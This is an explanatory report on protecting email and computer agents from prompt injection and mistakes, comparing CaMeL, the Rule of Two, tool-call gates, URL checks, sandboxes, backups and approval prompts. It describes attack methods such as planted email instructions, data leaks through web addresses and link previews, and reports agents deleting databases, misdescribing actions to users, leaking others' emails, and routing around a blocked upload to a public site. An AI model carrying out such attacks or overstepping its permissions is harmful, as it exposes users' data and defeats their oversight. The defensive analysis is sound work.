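4. Before sending, the interpreter applies a policy. If the user already trusts the address, the reminder goes out. Otherwise the user has to approve it.

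An instruction in the email to forward the whole inbox doesn't change the plan, because the plan existed before the email arrived. Better wording doesn't help the attacker, since no model that reads the email can add a step to the plan.

In the tests by He and colleagues, none of the four stock attacks succeeded against CaMeL. But the Gemini agent completed 38.0% of ordinary tasks with CaMeL, compared with 57.6% without it. CaMeL also made the agent slower, at about 165 seconds per task instead of 11 in the test that measured time per task. When every task contained an attack, agents completed about 43% of the user's tasks with or without CaMeL.

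Much of the difficulty comes from writing a program for data that the planning model can't see. A normal agent can look at a search result and work out its format, but CaMeL's planner needs a description of the format in advance.

CaMeL seems to reduce task completion less in more capable models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

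CaMeL's guarantee can fail when one agent passes work to another. In one demonstration, a coordinating agent asked a database agent for details of job applicants, then told a messaging agent to send Julie a summary. All three used CaMeL. An instruction planted in the database did not affect the first two agents' plans, but the coordinator pasted the summary, which carried the instruction, into its request to the messaging agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

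Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits such a request into an instruction, which can't contain anything derived from a tool's output, and outside data, which the receiving agent's planner can't read. Across the five models, stock attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without protection, so these attacks were a fairly easy test. The stronger argument for multi-CaMeL is that its interpreter blocks the route used by every attack that still succeeded when each agent had CaMeL.

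Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect this way, because the planner has to prepare for every window and pop-up in advance. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built such a system, which kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. Its plans averaged about 40 conditional branches, compared with about four in AgentDojo. An attacker could still choose which of those branches the agent followed. For example, a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement could make the agent click through to a malicious site, because closing cookie notices was already part of the plan.

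Someone also has to write and maintain CaMeL's policies. Willison calls CaMeL the first credible mitigation he has seen that doesn't add more AI, but he is nervous about leaving that work to ordinary users. *CaMeLoT* (2026) extends CaMeL with temporal logic, a formal notation for rules about the order of events. This lets software check a plan before running it, but someone still has to decide what the rules should be.

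Some useful requests don't fit the design. If a user asks an agent to do whatever a colleague's email asks, the planner can't write the steps without reading the email. Willison's *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) quotes researchers who openly accept this limit and describe designs that deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks.

Wen and colleagues tried a less rigid separation, in which temporary worker agents read the outside text and return only values in a fixed format, such as a date or an amount. The main agent can still revise its plan as those values arrive. Attacks succeeded 0.78% of the time on AgentDojo, and the agent completed 64.4% of ordinary tasks, compared with 63.5% without the defence.

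None of these designs corrects a misunderstanding between the user and the planner. If a user asks an agent to "sort out" duplicates and the planner writes a program that deletes them, CaMeL will run it unless a policy restricts deletion. The quarantined model can also write a wrong summary, either by mistake or because of instructions in an email.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simpler test for designers. Within one session, an agent that works without supervision should have no more than two of these properties:

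- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate externally.

If a task requires an agent to read untrusted content, use private data and send messages to outsiders, a person should approve the agent's actions, or the designer should add another reliable check. In Meta's example, a spam email contains instructions for a mail agent to forward its owner's inbox. The designer could let the agent read mail only from trusted senders, run it without any private data, or let it write only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the message.

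The rule resembles Willison's lethal trifecta, but its third property includes any change the agent can make, so the rule also covers a planted instruction to delete files. It is strict enough that the invoice agent has all three properties even if it can't send anything, because it reads strangers' mail, has access to a private mailbox and saves files. Software that only let the agent add new files to one folder might count as a reliable check.

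The trusted-sender version depends on those senders staying trustworthy. If an attacker takes over a friend's account, the agent will read the attacker's text without supervision.

Meta says the rule is not enough to protect against an agent's mistakes. In an example Meta gives, the rule allows a coding agent to change live company systems with little human intervention, as long as it reads only trusted material. That leaves a lot of room for mistakes. Filtering the PocketOS agent's inputs, for instance, would not have saved the company's database.

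### Read-only and draft-only access

Least privilege means giving a program only the access its task needs. For a mail agent, this often means read-only access, or permission to write drafts that a person has to send. This restriction works against both planted instructions and errors.

Considus' *Prompt injection, where each Proton Bridge MCP defence stops* (2026) describes a small company's mail connector that lets the owner choose one of three modes. In read-only mode, the agent gets no tool that can alter mail or files. The middle mode lets it file, label and draft messages, but leaves out the five tools that send mail. The third mode includes every tool.

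Considus recommends withholding a tool from the agent rather than providing it and refusing each dangerous use, because a refusal becomes part of the conversation, where a planted instruction can include arguments against it.

In the mode that allows sending, the connector also restricts recipients. It accepts an address that has appeared in a message's header, such as the sender's, but refuses one found only in the body or an attachment. This blocks an instruction to forward invoices to a new address mentioned in the text. By Considus's description, though, the sender of the malicious email is an acceptable recipient, so an attacker could ask the agent to reply with the invoices. This description is the developer's own and has not been independently tested.

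With this connector, the agent is also supposed to show the user a message before sending it and then set a confirmation flag. Considus calls this a "speed bump", because a manipulated agent could set the flag without the user's approval. If the runtime enforces approval, the agent can't bypass it this way, but people may approve too readily.

With draft-only access, the owner has a chance to notice that a contract is addressed to the wrong Anna Berg before sending it, but the agent can no longer answer routine mail while the owner is away. Read-only access prevents more damage but leaves the owner more work. With either restriction, the agent can still give the owner a false summary.

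### Rules that check each tool call

An agent sometimes needs a powerful tool for part of its work. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential may allow access to a system without determining which actions the agent may take there. A rule-based gate can decide whether to allow each tool call before it runs.

Zhao and colleagues built such a gate for OpenClaw and combined it with a filter for six kinds of suspicious text, including requests to ignore earlier instructions and claims of false authority. The gate then checked each proposed tool call, including its arguments and any shell command, and allowed it, blocked it or sent it to a person for review. If several rules applied, the strictest decision took effect.

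The gate also tracked earlier events in the session. For example, once the agent had opened sensitive material, later calls that could send data out needed review. After the gate had blocked too many calls, it blocked all further ones.

In LivePI, attacks on agents using GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded 27.2% of the time without the defences, and none succeeded with both in place. The researchers also ran 123 ordinary tasks with the defences on. The gate sent eight of the 899 tool calls (0.89%) for review and blocked one (0.11%), or about one interruption for every 14 tasks.

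These results do not show that the defence would work as well elsewhere. The researchers added seven rules specifically for the resources in their test:

- wallet files and keys
- firewall settings
- email
- sensitive documents
- login credentials
- sharing with outsiders
- system settings.

The defence's rules closely match the attackers' goals, which included finding wallet files, turning off the firewall and sending out a summary of the inbox. A planted instruction to change a figure in an ordinary spreadsheet might not match any of them. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they tailored the defence to LivePI and tested it with only one model.

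An attack also counts as stopped in the 0% figure if the gate sent the harmful call for review, so the figure is right only if the person reviewing the call would refuse it.

The low number of interruptions may not carry over to a mail agent either. The custom rules did not cover many of the tools used in the ordinary tasks, and Zhao and colleagues expect more interruptions where an agent handles more sensitive resources. Their email rule can require review even when the agent only reads or searches messages. The figures also don't measure how many of the 123 tasks the agent completed.

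A gate can still be one of the better protections against error because it runs outside the model, where compaction can't remove its rules. A rule requiring review for bulk deletion might have paused Summer Yue's agent even after it lost her instruction, if the gate recognised the shell command as a deletion. At PocketOS, by contrast, the rules against destructive commands were text instructions that worked only if the model followed them.

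AttriGuard, a different gate designed by He and colleagues, tests whether outside text caused the agent to propose a tool call. It repeats the step with the outside text rewritten to weaken any commands in it. If the agent no longer proposes the call, the gate treats the outside text as the cause and blocks the call. Stock attacks never succeeded, and adaptive attacks succeeded 6.6% of the time with Gemini, but each task took about three times as long. The gate would not stop a deletion caused by a misread request, because the user's own words would still lead the agent to propose the deletion.

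### Checks on outgoing web addresses

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains why a list of trusted sites is not enough to stop leaks through web addresses. A page on a trusted site may redirect the request to another site. A short list also produces so many warnings that people may learn to click through them.

OpenAI's safeguard, Safe Url, checks the exact web address an agent is about to open. OpenAI keeps an index of public web pages, built without access to users' conversations. If the address is in the index, it probably doesn't contain a particular user's secrets, and the agent can open it automatically. Otherwise, ChatGPT either tries another site or warns the user before opening the address.

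Checking outgoing addresses against an index of known addresses has an advantage over searching requests for names or account numbers. Encoding the data, as in ShadowLeak, can defeat such a search, but the resulting address would still not be in the index.

An attacker could still steal a password, for example, by publishing a page for each letter of the alphabet, waiting until the index includes them, and making the agent open them in the order that spells the password. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* suggests preventing the agent from opening the same address twice in a session, which would make such attacks harder but not impossible. It also warns that some OpenAI developers may not know about the safeguard and may leave it out of new features.

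The protection requires extra confirmations from users. OpenAI says some website owners ask it not to catalogue their sites, and ChatGPT then requests confirmation for every link to those sites. A car search link that reveals the user lives in London may also need approval, even if the user wants the search.

Safe Url guards against data leaks through web addresses. It does not check whether a page is truthful, and it can't prevent an agent from deleting a file or emailing the wrong contact.

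### Sandboxes

A sandbox is a restricted environment that separates a program from the rest of the computer. If an agent deletes everything it can reach inside one, the owner's other files survive, whether the agent was following a planted instruction or made a mistake.

A sandbox can also control network access. OpenAI runs the small applications that ChatGPT creates in a sandbox that detects unexpected communication and asks the user for consent. For web research, Meta suggests a sandboxed browser that isn't logged in to the user's accounts, so a malicious page can't use those accounts.

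A sandbox does not protect the accounts the owner connects to the agent. For example, running on a rented server did not stop the LivePI agent from sending real email. It also makes the agent less convenient, because the owner has to copy in the files the agent needs and check what comes out.

### A mail agent that loses permission to send

Suppose an owner runs an agent on a home computer and talks to it through Telegram. The agent can read, file, delete and send mail, open web pages, and use the owner's online storage. The owner is worried about planted instructions, so they withdraw the agent's permission to send mail and leave its other permissions in place.

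| Possible harm | After the change | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| The agent emails invoices to an attacker | Blocked, if the mail service enforces the limit | Nothing more needed for this route |
| The agent opens a web address containing private data | Still possible | No web access, or a check on addresses |
| A link preview in the chat sends out private data | Still possible | Turning off previews |
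| The agent shares a folder with an attacker | Still possible | Withdrawing permission to share |
| The agent writes a draft to the wrong person | Harmless unless the owner sends it | Checking recipients |
| The agent deletes the wrong emails by mistake | Unchanged | No permission to delete, or a backup |

The owner can close the first route completely only by removing the agent's permission to send in the mail service itself. If the owner only hides the "send" tool, an agent that can run commands may find another way to send. This owner's agent also files and deletes mail, so it needs a token that allows those actions but not sending.

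Willison (2024) explains in *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks* that chat services such as Slack and Discord fetch any address in a message to show a preview with its title and a picture. A planted instruction can make the agent put private data in a link to the attacker's site, and fetching the preview then sends the data there before anyone clicks. Programs that post to Slack can prevent this by turning previews off. PromptArmor reports that OpenClaw is exposed to this leak by default when used through Telegram.

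The change does not protect against mistaken deletion. If the owner asks the agent to clear out duplicates and it deletes the originals, the agent has used only its read and delete permissions, so the mistake is as likely as before and loses as many emails. A planted instruction to delete mail would also still work.

### Backups and undo

If an agent deletes data, a backup can let people restore it quickly, whether the agent made a mistake or an attacker caused the deletion. A backup doesn't prevent the mistake, and it is only useful if it is stored where the agent can't change it, unlike the backups at PocketOS.

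A bin or version history is often enough to undo a small error. It offers less protection if the agent can also empty the bin or delete old versions, so an owner who lets an agent delete files should withhold those permissions. The owner should also keep some older copies, in case a change goes unnoticed for a while.

Restoring a backup can erase legitimate work done since the backup was made. If an agent damages a folder at noon and the last copy dates from midnight, the owner has to recreate or merge the morning's changes. More frequent copies reduce that loss but use more storage.

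A backup can't undo a theft or recall a sent email. If the runtime delays each outgoing email, for example by an hour, the owner can cancel one addressed to the wrong person, but only if they check the queue in time.

### Safeguards compared

The table describes each safeguard used on its own.

| Safeguard | Planted instructions | Error | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter on incoming text | Stops many known attacks, misses plausible ones | No help | Rejects some honest mail |
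| Training to rank instructions | Makes attacks less likely to succeed | Little help | Can reduce performance on ordinary tasks |
| Fixed plan with data tracking (CaMeL) | Prevents new actions, and can restrict where data goes | Little help without extra policies | Fewer completed tasks, more time, policies to maintain |
| Rule of Two | Blocks the most serious attacks if the separation holds | Little help when the agent reads only trusted text | Less autonomy or access |
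| Rule-based gate on tool calls | Stops actions that match a rule | Stops actions that match a rule | Writing rules and reviewing calls |
| Safe Url | Stops most leaks through web addresses | No help with deletion or misdirected mail | Extra confirmations |
| Sandbox | Limits damage to what is inside or connected | Same limit | Moving files in and out |
| Read-only access | Prevents changes and sending, but not every leak | Prevents changes and sending | The user has to act on the results |
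| Draft-only access | Prevents sending without the user | Gives the user a chance to catch mistakes | The user has to check and send each message |
| Backup the agent can't change | Restores lost files, but can't recover secrets | Restores lost files | Storage and lost recent work |

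## What users accept when they connect an agent

People connect a mailbox by clicking "allow" on a permission screen. After that, they depend mostly on the safeguards the agent's maker has switched on, because few people choose safeguards individually.

### What people connect

Survey estimates of how many people use agents vary widely. Rijo (2026), in *40% of Americans would let AI agents act for them*, reports a survey of 7,675 people in which 8% of US adults used agentic AI and 18% called agents a good idea. The Paypers' *SEON survey on consumer trust in AI agents* reports that 68% of US adults use an agent for a personal task at least weekly. SEON, which sells fraud prevention software, surveyed 2,026 adults online in October 2026. The word "agent" probably meant different things in the two surveys, since many people might count any chatbot as one.

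SEON also asked people what they would share with an agent. About a third (34%) would share their calendar, 15% would share financial information and 32% would share nothing.

People seem more willing to connect AI to their applications at work. Barndoor AI's *Barndoor.ai Finds That 50% of Knowledge Workers Are Giving Unsanctioned AI Access* (2026) reports that half of survey participants had given AI access to work applications, most often email and calendar. The 50% figure does not separate approved tools from unapproved ones, although the headline calls the access unsanctioned. Barndoor sells software for controlling such access, so it benefits if employers find the number alarming.

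Nudge Security, another company with a product to sell, counted connections in its customers' systems instead of asking people about them. According to Help Net Security's *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (2026), 74% of those organisations had at least one connection to an Anthropic product and 67% had at least one to an OpenAI product. For both, people most often connected Google Workspace, which includes Gmail and Google Drive. The figures don't measure how many people have made these connections, because a company counts the same whether one employee has connected a mailbox or everyone has.

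### What the permission screen covers

On 19 August 2026, Anthropic's assistant Claude became able to send mail from Gmail and manage files in Google Drive, according to Android Authority's *Claude can now do almost anything you want in Gmail* (2026). To connect it, the user signs in to Google, which shows the permissions Claude is requesting. If the user agrees, Google issues a token granting those permissions.

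Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors* tells users that Google's permission screen mentions sending email. Google will therefore accept a request from Claude to send email even if the user connected the mailbox only to get summaries. A setting in Anthropic's software determines whether Claude asks the user first. The user has in effect agreed to broad access with Google and narrower access with Anthropic, and Anthropic can change its terms.

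In August, Claude asked for approval by default before sending, replying to or forwarding a message, as Tom's Guide's *Claude can now send Gmail emails* describes. Engadget's *Claude can help manage your email inbox* advised readers to leave that default alone. About ten weeks later, on 22 October, Anthropic announced in an update to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans.

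In auto mode, a classifier decides whether to allow each action instead of the user, and if it blocks one, Claude looks for another way to do the task. According to Anthropic's help page for the Google connectors in late November, Claude could use this mode to send mail and to share, move or trash files in Drive without asking the user. A user on one of those plans who wants to approve each email now has to choose manual mode, or set the tool to "Always ask" where that option exists. If these users followed Engadget's advice to leave the default alone, Claude could now send emails without their approval.

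Anthropic describes a third mode for Claude's Chrome extension, "Skip all approvals", in which neither the user nor a classifier checks anything. Anthropic tells people to use this mode only when they completely trust every action, connector and file involved in the task. Users can't meet that condition if the agent reads their incoming mail, because anyone can send them a message.

Defaults can also be stricter when no one is there to approve an action. Programmers can run Claude Code unattended from a script. Anthropic says that in recent versions such a run starts in manual mode unless the programmer has set another mode, and that the software refuses any tool call that needs approval unless a rule already allows it. A mail agent that checks the inbox overnight could work the same way, leaving any action that needs approval until morning.

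### What the warnings tell the user

Claude displays a warning about prompt injection when a user first allows it to send email, according to Engadget. The help page states that the classifier in auto mode "can miss risky actions." A user can't tell from this whether it misses one risky action in ten or one in ten thousand.

OpenAI gives ChatGPT users similar warnings. It also suggests that they limit an agent to the data its task needs, and use logged-out mode in OpenAI's Atlas browser when a task doesn't require an account. It warns against broad requests such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed", because they make it easier for hidden text to mislead the model. When an agent asks for confirmation, OpenAI advises users to check the details and make sure they are comfortable with any information the agent is about to share.

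This advice is sound, though OpenAI admits that it may not prevent every attack. But it requires the user to judge how much data the task needs, phrase the request narrowly and inspect the result. Someone who connected an agent to stop reading routine mail may not want to do any of this. People also don't usually check a colleague's outgoing mail, and The Decoder notes that OpenAI wants them to trust its agent like a highly competent, security-aware colleague.

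### How long a grant lasts

A permission a user gives for one afternoon's work normally stays in place until someone withdraws it. Nudge found that many connections remained after employees stopped using the tool. The user can disconnect Claude in Claude's settings and can also delete the connection from the list in their Google account.

An unused connection can still do harm, because the tool's provider holds a token that attackers can steal. In 2025, attackers stole tokens that customers had granted to Drift, a chat tool from Salesloft, and used them to take data from hundreds of companies' accounts on Salesforce, a service for managing customer records. The theft involved neither prompt injection nor an agent's mistake, and a customer who had stopped using Drift without disconnecting it could have been just as exposed.

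Developers leave access open too. Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* (2026) covers a 1Password survey of 1,000 security and engineering staff at large American firms. 1Password sells tools for managing passwords and other credentials. Of the developers, 40% gave agents access that continued after the task ended. At about four in ten organisations, agents could reach data that nobody had approved them to use. If professional developers leave access open, home users will probably do the same.

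### Who pays for a loss

SEON asked 2,026 people who should be responsible if an agent completes a fraudulent transaction, and only 885 gave an opinion. Of those, 65% named the company behind the agent, 14% themselves, 11% the merchant and 10% their bank or card provider. The 65% who named the company were about 28% of all respondents.

Who pays for a loss caused by an agent depends on the AI company's terms, the bank's rules and the law where the user lives. Before letting an agent pay bills, a user should check whether the AI company caps what it will pay for a loss, and whether the bank treats the agent's payments as authorised by the customer. The second question could matter more, because the bank may have seen only a valid instruction from the customer's own account.

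It can also be hard for users to prove that the agent, and not they, took an action. Help Net Security quotes Nudge on agents that work through an employee's credentials: "Your logs show the employee, not the agent". A home user whose agent sent a damaging email may have no evidence except the message in their own sent folder. The agent's record of the session would help if the user kept it and the other side accepted it.

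Companies also haven't settled internally who is accountable when an agent causes harm. Respondents to the 1Password survey disagreed about who is accountable, and 65% thought it should be someone else. Five per cent said the agent itself is accountable.

### Approval moves work to the user

An approval prompt makes the user the last check on the agent's work. If an approved action turns out to be harmful, there is a record that the user saw it and clicked "allow", which makes it harder to blame the company that built the agent.

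If an agent writes 50 messages a day and the user takes 20 seconds to check each one, approval takes about 17 minutes a day. A user who approves them much faster than that is probably not reading them. If checking takes much longer, the user may as well write some of the messages.

The best data on how people respond when an agent asks for approval come from Anthropic's study of Claude Code. Users approved 97% of requests, which were mostly for shell commands and changes to files. That figure doesn't by itself show carelessness, because if only one request in a thousand were dangerous, a perfectly attentive user would approve 99.9%.

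In an experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. Once in each session, the software replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the command had no effect. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured.

Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command and the rest approved it. Anthropic ran the same commands through auto mode's classifier, which blocked 937 (89%).

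Testers also paid less attention as they got used to the prompts. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after answering 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. Summer Yue had become overconfident in much the same way after her agent had behaved well for weeks.

The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers refused six that the classifier allowed. Requiring every command to pass both checks would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. In this study, a person answering every prompt would have added almost nothing to the classifier, and 110 dangerous commands would still have gone through.

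These numbers may not carry over directly to email. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. Catch rates may be higher for email, because shell commands are hard to read, while most people can tell that a message sending twelve invoices to an unknown address looks odd. They could also be lower, because the study used plainly dangerous commands and an attacker can make a malicious email look ordinary. Anthropic published the results to explain a change to its own product, so an independent replication with email would be valuable.

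Even an attentive user can only judge what the approval prompt displays. If the agent describes the action falsely, as it did in Straiker's test on Antigravity, careful reading may not help. The prompt is more useful if the runtime fills in the recipient, the attachments and the full text from the tool call, and leaves out the model's explanation.

### The case for asking less often

Users who get too many permission prompts find ways to avoid them. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval, and many of those rules allowed nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. In those sessions, the strict default may have protected users less than a looser one would have.

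Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. The difference suggests that people read plans, although they may reject one for reasons unrelated to danger, such as disliking the approach. A plan also comes only once per task and describes something the user cares about.

There is a reasonable argument for letting an agent do routine, reversible things freely and stopping it only for serious ones. Jason Meller of 1Password says more generally in Help Net Security's article that users have refused for two decades to slow down for the sake of security. He wants the secure option to be the easy one.

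Claude Code's auto mode uses a classifier that aims to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own systems. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Anthropic describes a case from its own staff in which an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier blocked the attempt and prompted the employee for a decision. If Claude Code had asked for approval at every step, an employee who had already approved 60 prompts that day might well have approved this one too.

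Some of Anthropic's other evidence is weaker. Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The harm was also graded by a model.

Anthropic also points to the outside test in which no planted instruction succeeded against auto mode. But attacks on its latest models had succeeded only 0.09% of the time even without added safeguards, so the test could show little about how much auto mode adds. Rehberger later succeeded against auto mode, which shows that attackers can find gaps in a classifier. A test with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, also found gaps. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response to the first results,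 it still missed 7% of attacks written to defeat it.

To ask rarely, a mail agent could seek approval only when a message goes to a new recipient, carries an attachment, or shares a file outside the household or firm. It could file and label messages without asking, and also move them to the bin if it can't empty the bin. A user might then see three questions a day instead of 50 and could give each one some thought. But the agent could still, without asking, send a reply that quotes private details to someone the user already writes to, so the software needs to check more than the recipient.

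### Risks people know about and risks they don't

Most people who connect an agent probably expect it to make mistakes. They have seen chatbots get facts wrong and can easily imagine a badly worded email. In the SEON survey, 42% of respondents said being able to reverse mistakes would increase their trust.

Users may know less about who else can influence the agent. The two most common fears about fraud among SEON's respondents, at 20% each, were that a scammer would gain access to the agent or the user's accounts, and that the agent would share personal information without permission. But "gain access" suggests a stolen password. Even if a user has a strong password and tells nobody about the agent, anyone who knows the user's email address can send text to the agent by emailing the user, and a button labelled "allow" doesn't make this obvious.

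In the 1Password survey, 47% of developers said an agent had taken an unintended action after following instructions buried in a web page, document, email or tool output. Some of those instructions may have been innocent, like an old handover note, so the figure isn't a count of attacks, but it does suggest that agents commonly follow buried instructions in ordinary use. Meller says his company's tests found that models recognised phishing almost perfectly, but that recognising it did not make an agent stop in the middle of a task.

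Users can also easily miss the risk that conditions will change after they agree to them, as happened in the Gmail example. Someone who connected Claude in August might have read the warning and sensibly decided that approval before every email made the risk acceptable, but the product soon worked differently. Anthropic announced the change and left a manual option, but users have to notice the announcement and know what the option is for.

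### Other people's mail

When a user connects a mailbox, the agent can read messages from people who never agreed to give it access, such as a sister writing about her divorce or a colleague writing about an illness. The user can weigh the benefit against the risk, but these people bear part of the risk and get no benefit.

The sister's text also goes to Anthropic. The company stores the data that Claude retrieves through its Google connectors, along with the chat that used it, on its own servers until the user deletes the chat. The sister can't delete that chat and probably doesn't know it exists.

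Anthropic says it doesn't train models on data from the connectors. But if users of its consumer products let it train on their chats, anything they paste from their mail may go into training, and so may Claude's answers that include specific details from that mail. A summary of the sister's message could therefore be used to improve a model even though the message itself could not.

Emails arguably belong partly to their recipients, who forward them, read them aloud and let secretaries open them. Anyone who writes to a busy executive knows that an assistant may see the message. This argument is fair for ordinary correspondence, but less convincing when a program that a stranger's text might control searches ten years of mail. In the Agents of Chaos trial, an agent gave other people's emails to a researcher who asked for them.

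Some users, such as doctors and lawyers, may owe patients or clients a duty of confidentiality that still applies after they click "allow", so the decision to connect an agent isn't theirs alone. For everyone else, a practical minimum is to keep the most sensitive correspondence in an account the agent can't open.

### Is it reasonable to accept the risk?

One reason to accept the risk is to save time. Many people spend hours a week on email, and an agent that sorts it and drafts routine replies could save them some of those hours. There is little evidence of how many. Anthropic reports that auto mode users on its business plans submit about 25% more code changes, but early adopters may have already been more productive, and the figure measures coding rather than email work.

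Many mistakes are also reversible. According to Engadget, Claude can move email to the bin or archive it, but can't permanently delete it. There are few confirmed thefts from ordinary users. People often accept comparable risks, such as giving a cleaner a key or using a webmail service that has been breached.

The shortage of confirmed thefts is weaker evidence of safety than people often assume. OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Gains Autonomous Gmail Email Sending, Raising Potential Risks* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, recorded no actual incidents with Claude's new Gmail abilities, but it dates from launch day. Some cases will also go unnoticed where logs can't distinguish an agent from its owner. In the 1Password survey, 33% of developers who use agents said their company had suffered a breach or security incident linked to non-human accounts with too much access.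 That category includes much more than AI agents, so the figure doesn't prove that agents are leaking data on a large scale, but it makes the lack of well-known victims less reassuring.

The stronger objection is that users haven't given informed consent, which requires some idea of what can happen and how likely it is. Permission screens list abilities, such as reading and sending mail, but don't explain that outsiders can try to direct the agent to use them. The warnings give no rates, so even the rough expected-loss calculation from earlier requires a user to guess how many hostile emails will arrive and how often the agent will obey one.

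National Law Review's *AI Agents Need More Than Curiosity* argues that companies should be open about what an agent can access and do, and how users can monitor or restrain it. That would help, but it leaves out the fact people are least likely to guess: the sender of an email can try to give the agent instructions. Companies could explain this in one sentence on the permission screen.

The Decoder goes further and says that using agents for banking or confidential documents is hard to justify until someone fixes the underlying flaw. This seems right for an agent that can move money without a limit, or read a client's files while browsing the web. It seems too strict for an agent that labels newsletters and drafts replies, because the worst plausible loss is small and the user can undo most of it.

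Nobody can give perfectly informed consent to complicated software, and people already install phone apps without understanding them. It matters more whether the possible loss would fall on the person who agreed and whether that person could bear it. A user can reasonably risk a misfiled invoice or an embarrassing email without knowing the exact odds. Risking a client's medical history is different, however small the chance of a leak, because the client hasn't agreed and a leak can't be undone.

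### Common grants and when they make sense

The table gives the worst plausible outcome of each permission when the agent also reads text from strangers. Outcomes in the second column often require another ability, such as opening web pages. An owner who can't meet the condition in the last column is better off withholding the permission.

| Grant | Worst result of a planted instruction | Worst error | Reasonable if |
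|---|---|---|---|
| Read mail | Private messages or login codes reach an attacker through a web request | The summary leaves out a legal deadline | The agent can't send data out by another route, and the user opens the original before acting on money or deadlines |
| Send mail | The agent sends confidential documents to an attacker, or spreads the attack to the user's contacts | A contract goes to the wrong person | Someone approves new recipients and attachments, and the prompt displays the actual message |
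| Read a folder | Every document in the folder reaches an attacker | The agent relies on an outdated version and the user acts on it | The folder holds only what the task needs, with no passwords or identity papers |
| Write to a folder | The agent changes a few figures or account numbers, and nobody notices for months | The agent overwrites the only copy of a document | The agent can only add files, or older versions survive where it can't reach them |
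| Run commands | An attacker controls everything the user's account can reach and installs a program that keeps running | The agent wipes the disk and any backup connected to it | The agent runs in a sandbox without the user's personal accounts, and the backups are elsewhere |
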